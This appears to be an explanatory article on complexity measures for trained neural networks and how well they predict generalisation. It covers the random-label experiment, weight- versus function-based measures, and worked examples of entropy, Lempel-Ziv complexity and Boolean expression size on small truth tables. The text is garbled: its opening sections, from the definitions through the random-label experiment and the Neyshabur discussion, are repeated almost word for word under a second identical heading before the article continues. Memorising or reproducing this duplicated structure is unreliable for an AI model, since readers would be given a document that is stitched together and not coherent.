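# Complexity measures for trained neural networks and how well they predict generalisation

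## What is being predicted, and what counts as a complexity measure

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network gives the right answers on a set of labelled examples, such as photographs labelled with what they show. This set is called the training set. The network is only useful if it also gives right answers on examples outside that set, which researchers call generalisation. A complexity measure is a number computed from a trained network, without using any new examples, in the hope that networks with lower numbers generalise better. There are dozens of these measures. Some are based on how far a computer could compress a description of the network's behaviour, and others on how large the weights are. Most are motivated by Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simpler of two explanations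 that fit the facts equally well.

### Errors and the gap between them

The training error of a classifier is the share of training examples it gets wrong. Its generalisation error is the share of unseen inputs it gets wrong. *Generalization bounds for deep learning* (Valle-Pérez and Louis, 2020) defines generalisation error more strictly, as the probability that the classifier mislabels a new input from the same source as the training data. Nobody can compute that probability exactly for photographs, so people estimate it on a test set not used in training. The generalisation gap is the generalisation error minus the training error.

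Suppose a network trains on 1,000 images and still gets 20 of them wrong. Its training error is 2%. On 5,000 fresh images it makes 600 mistakes, so its generalisation error is about 12% and its gap about 10 percentage points. A rival with no training mistakes and the same 12% on fresh images has a gap of 12 points, although the two are equally good in use. The gap tells us how far the training score flatters a network, which is a different thing from how good the network is. (A network that guesses among ten classes is wrong about 90% of the time on old and new images alike, and has almost no gap.)

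Modern networks often reach zero training error, which makes the gap equal to the generalisation error, and the literature uses the two interchangeably with little comment. Some papers use "generalization error" for the gap itself. Others, including *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), compute the gap from losses instead of error rates. The loss is the smooth penalty that training is designed to minimise.

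### The random-label experiment

The classical explanation of a small gap relies on capacity, the flexibility of the whole set of functions a network design can express. If that set is too inflexible to fit arbitrary data, a good fit to the training data is unlikely to be an accident. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) sets out the theorems behind this explanation. A learner is guaranteed a small gap, whatever the source of the data, only if its set of functions has finite capacity, and lower capacity gives a stronger guarantee. Parameter count and VC dimension are two measures of capacity.

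Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, checked whether this could account for the networks people were actually using. They took CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour images in ten classes, replaced every training label with a random one, and trained standard networks on the result with unchanged settings. No rule now connected image to label, so there was nothing to learn, and a network of limited capacity should have failed to fit the data. These are their accuracies with the usual aids against overfitting switched off:

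| Network | Weights | Real labels: training / test | Random labels: training / test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 100% / 85.75% | 100% / 9.78% |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 100% / 76.07% | 99.82% / 9.86% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 100% / 52.39% | 100% / 10.48% |

The Inception network has a gap of about 14 points with the true labels and 90 with random labels. Training on random labels took only a small constant factor longer. On ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 categories, a larger Inception network fitted 95.20% of the random labels. Corrupting only a fraction of the CIFAR-10 labels left training error at zero, but test error rose steadily with the fraction corrupted, towards the 90% expected from guessing.

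Both columns have the same network design, number of weights, training algorithm and images. Any quantity that depends only on these therefore has the same value whether the gap is 14 points or 90, so it cannot explain the difference.

Sterkenburg and colleagues explain that the network's *effective* capacity, the range of functions that training can reach, is also large, because the same training procedure reached functions that fit pure noise. The classical account therefore can't be defended by arguing that training reaches only a small, well-behaved part of what the network could express. Techniques for reducing overfitting don't rescue the account either. Random cropping of the images and weight decay (a penalty on large weights) together raised Inception's test accuracy from 85.75% to 89.05%, a useful gain but small compared with the accuracy it reached without them. AlexNet with weight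 decay was an exception to the general pattern, as it failed to fit the random labels.

The theorems still hold, but they guarantee a small generalisation gap only where capacity is low, which is not the case for these networks. Ten years on, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep learning theory, still uses the experiment to show that what a network can express does not explain how it generalises.

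### What a measure has to do

If the network's design cannot explain the gap, the explanation must depend on the function the trained network computes, or on its weights. "Complexity" then refers to a property of one trained network, whereas in classical theory it referred to a property of a whole set of functions.

*Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* (Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues, 2017) connects the two senses. A measure assigns a non-negative number to every function the network could express. If a trained network scores 50, for example, the functions that score 50 or less form a smaller set that includes it. That set may have low capacity even when the full set does not, and a guarantee for the smaller set covers the trained network. Sterkenburg and colleagues are sceptical of the way people use arguments like this. The guarantee comes from the set's low capacity, so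 a small set of only complicated functions would get the same one. They know of no theorem that links the simplicity of an individual model, as such, to a small generalisation gap. I think the two positions are compatible, but only because Neyshabur's approach requires working out the capacity of the low-scoring set separately for each measure.

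## What is being predicted, and what counts as a complexity measure

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network gives the right answers on a set of labelled examples, called the training set. These might be photographs, each labelled with the name of the thing it shows. The network is only useful if it also gives right answers on examples outside that set, which is called generalisation. A complexity measure is a number computed from a trained network, without using any new examples, in the hope that networks with lower numbers generalise better. There are dozens of these measures. Some score how far a computer could compress a description of the network's behaviour, and others score how large the weights are. Most are based on Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simpler of two explanations that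 fit the facts equally well.

### Errors and the gap between them

The training error of a classifier is the share of training examples it gets wrong. Its generalisation error is the share of unseen inputs it gets wrong. *Generalization bounds for deep learning* (Valle-Pérez and Louis, 2020) defines generalisation error more strictly, as the probability that the classifier misclassifies a new input from the same source as the training data. Nobody can compute that probability exactly for photographs, so people estimate it on a test set not used in training. The generalisation gap is the generalisation error minus the training error.

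Suppose a network trains on 1,000 images and still gets 20 of them wrong. Its training error is 2%. On 5,000 fresh images it makes 600 mistakes, so its generalisation error is about 12% and its gap about 10 percentage points. A rival with no training mistakes and the same 12% on fresh images has a gap of 12 points, although the two are equally good in use. The gap measures how far the training score flatters a network, which is a different thing from how good the network is. (A network that guesses among ten classes is wrong about 90% of the time on old and new images alike, and has almost no gap.)

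Modern networks often reach zero training error. The gap between generalisation error and training error then equals the generalisation error, and papers switch between the two with little comment. Some papers use "generalization error" to mean the gap. Others, including *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), subtract losses instead of error rates. The loss is the smooth penalty that training is designed to reduce.

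### The random-label experiment

The classical explanation of a small gap relies on capacity, the flexibility of the whole set of functions that a network design can express. If that set is too inflexible to fit arbitrary data, a good fit to the training data is unlikely to be an accident. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) sets out the theorems behind this, which show that a learner is guaranteed a small gap, whatever the source of the data, only if the capacity of its set of functions is finite. Lower capacity gives a stronger guarantee. Parameter counts and VC dimension are two measures of capacity.

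Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, checked whether this could account for the networks people were actually using. They took CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour images in ten classes, replaced every training label with a random one, and trained standard networks on the result with unchanged settings. No rule now connected image to label, so there was nothing to learn, and a network of limited capacity should have failed to fit the data. These are their accuracies with the usual aids against overfitting switched off:

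| Network | Weights | Real labels: training / test | Random labels: training / test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 100% / 85.75% | 100% / 9.78% |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 100% / 76.07% | 99.82% / 9.86% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 100% / 52.39% | 100% / 10.48% |

The Inception network's gap between training and test error is about 14 points with the true labels and 90 with random ones. Training on random labels took only a small constant factor longer. On ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 categories, a larger Inception network fitted 95.20% of the random labels. Corrupting only a fraction of the CIFAR-10 labels left training error at zero, but test error rose steadily with that fraction, towards the 90% expected from guessing.

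The network design, number of weights, training algorithm and images are the same for both kinds of label. Any quantity that depends only on these therefore has the same value whether the gap is 14 points or 90, so it cannot explain the difference.

Sterkenburg and colleagues explain that training can reach a large set of functions, since the same procedure also reached functions that fit pure noise. The classical account therefore can't be defended by claiming that training reaches only a small, well-behaved part of what the network could express, and that its *effective* capacity is therefore low. Techniques for reducing overfitting don't save the account either. Random cropping of the images and weight decay (a penalty on large weights) together raised Inception's test accuracy from 85.75% to 89.05%, a small gain compared with the accuracy it reached without them. These techniques also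 don't always stop a network from fitting noise, though AlexNet with weight decay failed to fit the random labels.

The experiment does not contradict the theorems, which guarantee a small generalisation gap when capacity is low, because these networks don't have low capacity. Ten years later, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep learning theory, still uses the experiment to show that what a network can express does not explain how it generalises.

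### What a measure has to do, and who wants one

If the network's design cannot explain the gap, the explanation has to involve the function the trained network computes, or its weights. "Complexity" then describes a single trained network, whereas in classical theory it described a whole set of functions.

*Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* (Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues, 2017) connects the complexity of a single function to the capacity of a set of functions. Suppose a measure assigns a non-negative score to every function the network could express, and a trained network scores 50. The set of functions that score 50 or less may have low capacity even when the full set does not, and a guarantee for that smaller set can cover the trained network. Sterkenburg and colleagues are sceptical of appeals to simplicity. Classical guarantees come from the low capacity of a set, and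 they would apply equally to a small set made up entirely of complicated functions. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that links the simplicity of an individual model, as such, to a small generalisation gap. The two positions are compatible only because the first relies on the capacity of the low-scoring set, which someone must work out separately for each measure. For networks of practical size, the resulting upper limits on error are mostly vacuous, meaning they are 100% or more.

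*Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) therefore does not require proof. In this paper, a complexity measure may depend on the trained weights, the optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the weights) and the training data, but never on held-out data. Lower values should go with smaller gaps, ideally for every pair of trained networks. Only the order matters, so a measure whose values run into the billions could still rank networks perfectly.

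In *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization*, a republication of their earlier paper, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2021) use the random-label experiment to set a minimum standard: a measure with the same value on real and random labels cannot be a good one. They also show that one plausible measure, the norm of the solution (the overall size of its coefficients), can rise while test error falls. They used a kernel method, a simpler relative of neural networks, to fit a set of handwritten digits exactly. Filtering the images beforehand raised the norm from about 220 to 390 and halved the test error from 1.2% to 0.6%.

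Anyone with plenty of labelled data can measure generalisation without a complexity measure, by setting aside 5,000 examples and counting the mistakes. But labels are often scarce, and examples used to choose between models cannot be used to train them. *NeurIPS 2020 Competition* (Jiang, Foret and colleagues, 2020) describes a contest to predict generalisation gaps from trained networks and their training data. The organisers had this problem in mind, particularly for programs that search through many network designs automatically. They also mention safety-critical uses such as self-driving vehicles, where one would like a guarantee. That requires a proven bound rather than a correlation, and the usual bounds assume that new data come from the same source as the old, which is doubtful for a car on unfamiliar roads. Another motive is curiosity about why these networks work at all, since a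 test score shows that a network generalises but not why.

### Measures of the function and measures of the weights

Two networks can have different weights and compute exactly the same function. For example, a unit might multiply its input by 2, apply a ReLU (a common component that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero), and multiply the result by 3. Changing the 2 to 20 and the 3 to 0.3 leaves the output the same for every input but raises the sum of the squared weights from 13 to about 400. Cheng and colleagues describe the same rescaling for whole layers.

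A function-based measure depends only on which outputs the network gives to which inputs, so it cannot change under such a rescaling. A weight-based measure uses the weights themselves, or the way the loss rises when someone nudges them, or the margins, which are the amounts by which the score for the correct class beats the best rival score. (Margins are visible in the outputs, but researchers mostly use them to put weight sizes on a common scale, so they belong with the weights in practice.)

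Generalisation error depends only on the function a network computes and the source of the data, so a weight-based measure can predict it only to the extent that training links particular weights to particular functions. This link can be weak. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, proved that for networks whose outputs are insensitive to the scale of their weights, one can choose a schedule of training settings that inflates the weights by orders of magnitude while the network computes the same function at every step as it would under ordinary training. Cheng and colleagues found that the plain size of the weights can still be informative in suitable regimes, such as ordinary training with weight decay, perhaps because the penalty keeps the weights from drifting to arbitrary scales. Function-based measures have a practical drawback. An image classifier has too many possible inputs to list,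 so one has to choose a sample, and the result may depend on that choice.

### Boolean functions and truth tables

With small enough inputs, one can list everything. A Boolean function takes *n* bits, each 0 or 1, and returns a single bit. There are 2ⁿ possible inputs, and the function's truth table is the list of its outputs for all of them in a fixed order. Here is the function that returns the majority vote of three bits, beside a function that a network might have learned from the first six rows:

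| Input | Target function | Learned function | In the training set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| 001 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| 010 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| 011 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| 101 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| 110 | 1 | 1 | no |
| 111 | 1 | 0 | no |

The target function is the true rule behind the labels, with truth table 00010111. The learned function is whatever the network computes after training, here 00010110. The network's training error is zero, but it gets one of the two unseen inputs wrong, so its generalisation error is 50%. This figure is exact because the table contains every possible input. Each function is also a string of 0s and 1s, and there are many ways to measure the complexity of a string.

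*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) studies networks with seven binary inputs and one binary output. The truth table has 128 rows, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, about 3 × 10³⁸, and the paper's network, with two hidden layers of 40 units, can express almost all of them. If such a network is trained on 64 of the rows, 2⁶⁴ different functions fit the training data perfectly, one for every way of filling in the other 64 rows. On average, these functions get half of the unseen rows wrong, so if trained networks do better than chance, something in the network or its training must favour some of these functions over others. The paper also applies the approach to images in a limited way, by treating the labels that a network gives to 1,000 CIFAR-10 images as its function.

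### Complex targets and complex networks

The claim that complexity predicts generalisation can mean either that networks generalise worse when the rule they have to learn is complex, or that, among networks trained on the same task, those that end up more complex generalise worse.

The claim about targets is well supported. On the seven-bit problem, Valle Pérez and colleagues found that generalisation error rose with the complexity of the target function. *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions* (2018) cites a proof that the error grows with the target's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces it, provided the learner always returns the simplest function that fits the data. Real networks at best approximate such a learner.

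None of this helps to choose between networks trained on the same task, since they all share a target. Yet Jiang and colleagues, the competition's organisers, report pairs of such networks with the same architecture and 100% training accuracy whose test accuracies differ by up to 20 percentage points, depending on the optimiser's settings. The claim about networks also doesn't follow from the claim about targets. A network that learned the target exactly would make no mistakes, so any function simpler than the target would do worse, even if it fitted the training data. Simpler networks can therefore generalise better on a given task only if the networks being compared tend to err by being too complex.

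Experiments also show that a measure can succeed at one kind of comparison and fail at another. Zhang and Louis compared two measures on ResNet-50, a standard image network, across three image collections of increasing difficulty. The first was a function-based bound that rests on the marginal likelihood, the probability that a network with random weights gives every training input its correct label. It ranked the collections correctly by difficulty, but by construction it has the same value whichever optimiser is used, so it cannot rank networks that differ only in their optimiser. The second, a weight-based measure reputed to be among the most reliable for comparing trained networks, gave nearly identical values on all three collections.

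Replacing real labels with random ones changes what a network has to learn. Neyshabur and colleagues trained networks on both and found that four measures built from weight norms and margins were all higher for random labels, as one would hope. One of the four used the product of the layers' spectral norms, which measure how much each layer can stretch its input. When Jiang and colleagues varied the training settings but not the labels, a bound based on that product had a strong negative correlation with the generalisation gap, although a useful measure would correlate positively.

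## Computing entropy, Lempel-Ziv complexity and Boolean expression size from a truth table

Kolmogorov complexity, the best-known measure of a string's complexity, is the length of the shortest program that prints the string. It also applies to a truth table, which can be written as a string, but no algorithm can compute it for every string, so researchers use stand-ins. Truth-table entropy depends only on how many 1s the table contains. Lempel-Ziv complexity depends on how much of the string repeats earlier parts of it. Boolean expression size depends on how short a logical formula for the function can be.

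### Kolmogorov complexity and why nobody can compute it

A short program can print 64 copies of "01" in a row by using a loop, but the results of 128 coin tosses almost certainly have no program much shorter than one that contains the whole string. This is because there are 2¹²⁸ strings of 128 bits but fewer than 2¹¹⁸ programs of under 118 bits, and each program prints at most one string. So fewer than one string in 1,000 has a program more than 10 bits shorter than the string itself. Each 128-bit string is the truth table of a seven-input function, so nearly all seven-input functions are about as complex as they could be.

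The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, give the standard reply, the invariance theorem. For any two general-purpose languages, the two complexities of a string differ by at most a constant that is the same for every string. This is because a program in one language can begin with an interpreter for the other, and the interpreter's length doesn't depend on the string. The constant hardly matters for a string of a billion bits, but an interpreter could easily be longer than 128 bits, so the theorem is little help with 128-bit truth tables. One could even design a language with a one-symbol command for any chosen string, and that string would then count as simple.

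The obvious way to compute Kolmogorov complexity is to run every possible program, shortest first, until one prints the string. Some programs run for ever, though, and no general method can tell these from programs that are merely slow. A short argument rules out cleverer methods too. Suppose some program could compute the complexity of any string. Someone could then write a second program that goes through all strings in order, computes the complexity of each, and prints the first one whose complexity exceeds a billion bits. The second program consists of the first plus a few lines, so it is probably much shorter than a billion bits. Yet it prints a string that, by definition, no program that short can print. (If the first program were itself enormous, a higher threshold would produce the same contradiction.)

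Upper bounds on Kolmogorov complexity are easy to find. A compressed file and the program that unpacks it can together print the original string, so their combined length can't be less than the string's Kolmogorov complexity. No method can show in general that nothing shorter exists. Entropy, Lempel-Ziv complexity and Boolean expression size are looser measures than these bounds. None of them gives the length of an actual program, but each should be low when a short description exists.

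### Five functions of three inputs

Five small functions show how the scores work and where they disagree. The rows of each truth table run in numerical order (000, 001, 010, ..., 111), the same order that Mingard, Rees and colleagues use.

| Function | The output is 1 when | Truth table |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | never | 00000000 |
| Single variable x₃ | the third input is 1 | 01010101 |
| AND | all three inputs are 1 | 00000001 |
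| Majority | at least two inputs are 1 | 00010111 |
| Parity | an odd number of inputs are 1 | 01101001 |

Most people would probably call the constant and the single variable the simplest of these. Parity is harder to judge because its rule fits in a few words, but its output changes whenever any one input changes, so you need all three inputs to know the output.

### Truth-table entropy

Entropy needs only the share of 1s in the table, *p*. Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Networks Are a priori Biased Towards Boolean Functions with Low Entropy*, define it as

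H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

where a term with a share of zero counts as zero. For AND, one row in eight is a 1. The 1s contribute 1/8 × 3 = 0.375 and the 0s contribute 7/8 × 0.193 = 0.169, which makes 0.54 bits. The constant function has entropy 0. The single variable, majority and parity each have four 1s and four 0s, so all three have entropy 1, the maximum. (Output entropy, which measures how spread out a network's predicted class probabilities are, is a different quantity and belongs with the weight-based measures.)

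Entropy's main weakness is that it ignores how the 1s are arranged, which is why the single variable and parity tie. About 10³⁰ seven-input functions have exactly 32 1s among their 128 outputs, and all have entropy 0.81. Mingard, Rees and colleagues point out that these include a table with 32 1s followed by 96 0s as well as tables with the 1s scattered at random. The orderly table belongs to a function that returns 1 when the first two inputs are both 0. Most of the scattered tables have no description much shorter than a list of where the 1s are.

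Valle Pérez and colleagues call entropy a fundamental but weak measure. Low entropy guarantees some simplicity, but a function with high entropy can have almost any complexity. A function with very few 1s always has a fairly short formula, because one can write out each row that gives a 1 and join them with ORs. If there are very few 0s instead, one can do the same for the 0s and negate the result. Mingard, Skalse and colleagues use this to show that the shortest formula has fewer than 2*nk* two-input operations, where *n* is the number of inputs and *k* is the number of 1s or the number of 0s, whichever is smaller. A seven-input function with five 1s therefore needs fewer than 70 operations. With 64 1s the bound is 896, which is too large to be useful.

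One fix is to count longer blocks instead of single bits. In *Beyond Typical Strings*, Erturk, Sharkey and colleagues (2026) slide a window of *k* bits along the string, compute the entropy of the blocks that appear, and multiply it by the string's length divided by *k* to estimate a description length. For the 128-bit string 0101…, single-bit entropy gives an estimate of 128 bits. With ten-bit windows, only two different blocks appear, in nearly equal numbers, so the block entropy is about 1 bit and the estimate falls to about 13 bits. On 200-bit strings, they found that this ten-bit version agreed very well with the more sophisticated compression measures they tried. However, a string needs at least 1,033 bits to contain every possible ten-bit block, and on shorter strings the method tends to underestimate the complexity of a random source.

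### Lempel-Ziv complexity

Abraham Lempel and Jacob Ziv introduced their measure in 1976. It divides a string into phrases from left to right. At each step, the algorithm finds the longest stretch that also starts at an earlier position in the string, and ends the phrase one symbol after that stretch. The earlier copy may overlap the new phrase. If the string ends before that extra symbol, the remaining stretch is the last phrase.

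For majority, 00010111, the first phrase is 0, since there is nothing earlier to copy. The next two bits, 00, also occur starting at the first bit, but 001 does not occur earlier, so the second phrase is 001. After that, 01 has already occurred but 011 has not, so the third phrase is 011. The last bit, 1, is the fourth phrase.

The score comes from the number of phrases. Valle Pérez and colleagues use this version:

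K = log₂(L) × (F + B) / 2,

where L is the length of the string, F is the number of phrases when the algorithm reads it forwards and B the number when it reads it backwards. A phrase can take the form of an instruction to copy from an earlier position, and naming one of L positions takes about log₂(L) bits, so the product approximates the length of a full description. Reading in both directions makes the score finer-grained, because the two counts can differ.

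| Function | Forwards | Backwards | Phrases | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 · 0000000 | 0 · 0000000 | 2 and 2 | 3 |
| x₃ | 0 · 1 · 010101 | 1 · 0 · 101010 | 3 and 3 | 9 |
| AND | 0 · 0000001 | 1 · 0 · 000000 | 2 and 3 | 7.5 |
| Majority | 0 · 001 · 011 · 1 | 1 · 110 · 100 · 0 | 4 and 4 | 12 |
| Parity | 0 · 1 · 10 · 100 · 1 | 1 · 0 · 01 · 011 · 0 | 5 and 5 | 15 |

The formula would give the constant function a score of 6, but its score is 3 because a separate rule assigns log₂(L) to strings of all 0s or all 1s. *Simplicity bias, algorithmic probability, and the random logistic map* (2024) explains that reproducing such a string requires only its length, which takes about log₂(L) bits to specify, whereas the phrase count is 2 whatever the length.

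Three of the five scores are greater than 8, although no eight-bit string should need much more than eight bits to describe. The same 2024 paper notes that this is common with short strings and corrects it by rescaling, so that the simplest string a system can produce scores 0 and the most complex scores the logarithm of the number of possible outputs. If all 256 three-input functions are possible, the five scores become 0, 4, 3, 6 and 8 bits, and their ranking stays the same. Mingard, Rees and colleagues mention that the measure also makes differences between very complex strings look larger than theory would predict, which rescaling does not correct.

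#### A long string with high entropy and low complexity

The advantage of Lempel-Ziv complexity over entropy is clearer with seven inputs. The function that copies its last input has the 128-bit truth table 0101…. The first two phrases are 0 and 1, and the remaining 126 bits form a single phrase because each bit repeats the one two places earlier. Reading the string backwards also gives three phrases. Since log₂(128) is 7, the score is 7 × 3 = 21, only 14 above the lowest possible, while the entropy is 1, the highest possible.

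Typical strings score far higher. Erturk and colleagues used a forwards-only version of the measure to estimate how common each score is among all strings of a given length. They found that the most common scores are close to the string's length, which for 128 bits means about 18 phrases. Random sampling would almost never find a very low score, so they needed a special sampling method to study those. Seven-input parity falls in between, with 13 phrases in each direction and a score of 91.

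Many people also use the name "Lempel-Ziv" for a different algorithm that the same two people published in 1978. In the 1978 version each phrase must be an earlier phrase plus one bit, so it cannot copy a long stretch in one step. It divides the 128-bit string 0101… into 22 phrases, while the 1976 version divides it into three. Erturk and colleagues also found the 1978 version much less stable. When they flipped single bits in 200-bit strings, giving equal weight to every level of complexity, the score changed on average by 36 for the 1978 version and by 7.8 for the 1976 version, which is about what one extra phrase adds to the score.

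#### The order of the rows

Lempel-Ziv complexity depends on the order chosen for the rows of the truth table, and a function has no natural row order. Even renumbering the input variables can change the score. With three inputs, copying the first gives the string 00001111 and copying the last gives 01010101, and both score 9. Copying the middle input gives 00110011, which has four phrases and scores 12, although it seems no more complicated to copy than the others.

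Valle Pérez and colleagues acknowledge that the order is not a feature of the function, but expect its effect to be negligible if the order is simple. This is right for Kolmogorov complexity, since a short program can convert one simple order into another, but it can be badly wrong for the Lempel-Ziv score. A Gray code, a standard order that a very short program can generate, lists the inputs so that each row differs from the one before in exactly one bit: 000, 001, 011, 010, 110, 111, 101, 100. Each step therefore reverses the parity, so parity's truth table becomes 01010101 and its score drops from 15 to 9. With seven inputs, the score drops from 91 to 21, which is the score for copying a single input in the usual order.

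If the rows were sorted by output, with 0s first, every function with equal numbers of 0s and 1s would have the same very simple string. Mingard, Rees and colleagues answer that a complicated order takes many bits to specify, and a complete description of the function would have to include them. Fixing numerical order in advance stops anyone from hiding complexity in the order, but it does not make the order neutral, as parity shows.

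#### Regularity without repetition

Lempel-Ziv complexity is low only when parts of the string repeat, so it is high for strings that have short descriptions but hardly any repetition. Valle Pérez and colleagues give the digits of pi as an example. A short program can print any number of them, but they contain too little repetition for a compression algorithm to use, so it compresses them no better than random digits. The same is true of the output of a good pseudorandom number generator, which is a short procedure designed to produce random-looking bits.

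This error is mostly overestimation, because a long string that splits into very few phrases must have a short description, but one that splits into many phrases may have one too. *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* (2019) argues that theories which use an output's complexity to predict how often a system produces it should fail when a significant share of the outputs come from simple procedures but compress poorly. Valle Pérez and colleagues think it unlikely that neural networks produce many such functions. As some evidence, they report finding no function with both a high Lempel-Ziv score and a high probability of arising from random weights, but they describe when the approximation holds as a deep problem that needs further research.

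### Boolean expression size

The remaining stand-in is the length of the shortest formula for the function itself. The formula may use AND, OR and NOT, and it usually has to be a sum of products, meaning a set of ANDs joined by ORs. The standard way to find a short formula is the Quine-McCluskey algorithm, developed in the 1950s to simplify logical expressions and circuits.

The algorithm begins with the rows whose output is 1. For majority these are 011, 101, 110 and 111. Each row is a product of all three inputs, with NOTs where the row has 0s, so 011 stands for "NOT x₁ AND x₂ AND x₃". If two rows differ in exactly one position, that input makes no difference between them and the algorithm merges them, with a dash in that position:

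- 011 and 111 merge into −11, which is x₂ AND x₃.
- 101 and 111 merge into 1−1, which is x₁ AND x₃.
- 110 and 111 merge into 11−, which is x₁ AND x₂.

Merged products can merge again if their dashes are in the same place and they differ in one other position. None of these can. Products that cannot merge any further are called prime implicants.

The next step is to choose a set of prime implicants that covers every row with output 1, using as few as possible. For majority there is no real choice, because 011, 101 and 110 each appear in only one of the three products. The result is

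(x₂ AND x₃) OR (x₁ AND x₃) OR (x₁ AND x₂).

This has three ANDs and two ORs, so the expression size is 5.

For the single variable, the rows 001, 011, 101 and 111 merge in pairs, and the pairs merge again into −−1, which is x₃. This expression has no operations, so its size is 0. The constant has no rows with output 1 and also has size 0. AND outputs 1 only for row 111, which gives x₁ AND x₂ AND x₃. This has two operations, so its size is 2.

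Parity is the worst case. It outputs 1 on rows 001, 010, 100 and 111, and any two of these differ in two positions, so none can be merged. The formula therefore needs a full term for each row. Each term uses two ANDs, three ORs join the terms, and the 0s require six NOTs, for a total of 8 + 3 + 6 = 17 operations.

#### Choosing a cover

Covering the rows can be hard even when finding the prime implicants was easy. In *Measuring logic complexity can guide pattern discovery in empirical systems*, Gherardi and Rotondo (2018) give the example of a function that returns 1 when one or two of its three inputs are 1. It has six rows to cover and six prime implicants, each covering two rows, and every row is covered by two of them. Three well-chosen prime implicants are enough, but someone who starts with a bad pair will need four. The number of combinations grows very quickly with more inputs. Gherardi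 and Rotondo identify this as the set cover problem, which is NP-hard, so no known method is both fast and exact for all cases. They used the exact algorithm for functions of up to nine inputs and recommend approximate programs for much larger ones. An approximate program may return a formula that is longer than necessary, which makes the measured complexity too high.

The same function shows the cost of insisting on a sum of products. Its shortest formula of that kind has three ANDs, two ORs and three NOTs, or eight operations. Without the restriction, one can write

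(x₁ OR x₂ OR x₃) AND NOT (x₁ AND x₂ AND x₃),

which has six. Negation also changes the score. AND has size 2, but its opposite, which returns 0 only for 111, has the formula (NOT x₁) OR (NOT x₂) OR (NOT x₃), with size 5. Entropy and Lempel-Ziv complexity are the same for a function and its opposite.

#### What to count, and which operations to allow

Papers define Boolean expression size differently. Valle Pérez and colleagues count the operations in the minimised sum of products. Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, count both operations and variables, so majority scores 11 and parity 29. Gherardi and Rotondo count only the products and divide by the number of rows, which gives 3/8 for majority and 4/8 for parity. Mingard, Skalse and colleagues count the two-input operations, leaving out NOTs,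 in the shortest formula of any shape. For majority, (x₁ AND x₂) OR (x₃ AND (x₁ OR x₂)) reduces the count to 4. Mingard, Skalse and colleagues consider the various definitions largely interchangeable because they tend to give similar values for a given function. The definitions do rank these five functions in much the same order, but values from different papers are not directly comparable.

The set of permitted operations makes a much bigger difference. Parity of *n* inputs has output 1 in half of its 2ⁿ rows, and no two of those rows merge, so its sum of products has 2ⁿ⁻¹ products, which Gherardi and Rotondo note is the most any function can need. For seven inputs, that is 64 products and 671 operations, counting NOTs. If XOR, which returns 1 when its two inputs differ, is also permitted, seven-input parity can be written as x₁ XOR x₂ XOR … XOR x₇, which has six operations.

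Functions can also be built from parities. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) describes functions as weighted sums of parities, each taken over some subset of the inputs, and measures a function's complexity by its degree, the size of the largest subset it needs. Three-input parity is more complex than three-input AND when both are built from AND, OR and NOT, but as a sum of parities it needs only one term, while AND needs eight. Both have degree 3, so they are equally complex by that measure.

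The choice of operations can change the size of a Boolean expression by a factor that grows with the number of inputs. XOR, for example, has a short formula in AND, OR and NOT, but an expression without XOR must contain that replacement in full every time it is needed. The invariance theorem limits the difference to a fixed amount only for programs, which can define XOR once and reuse it.

### The three scores side by side

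| Function | Entropy | Lempel-Ziv complexity | Expression size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| x₃ | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| AND | 0.54 | 7.5 | 2 |
| Majority | 1 | 12 | 5 |
| Parity | 1 | 15 | 17 |

On all three measures, the constant function scores lowest or ties for lowest, and parity scores highest. The single variable's rank depends on the measure. It has maximum entropy, and compared with AND it has a smaller expression size but a higher Lempel-Ziv score. No ranking is the correct one, because a short formula and a repetitive string are different kinds of simplicity. Only experiments can show which kind is associated with good generalisation.

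The measures also respond differently to small mistakes, which matters because trained networks often learn a function that only nearly matches the simple one. Suppose a network learns to copy the last of seven inputs but gets one of the 128 rows wrong, returning 1 for 1000000. The entropy falls only slightly, from 1 to 0.9998. The Lempel-Ziv score rises from 21 to 28 because the exception adds one phrase. The expression size rises from 0 to 11 because the formula must now include a separate product for that row.

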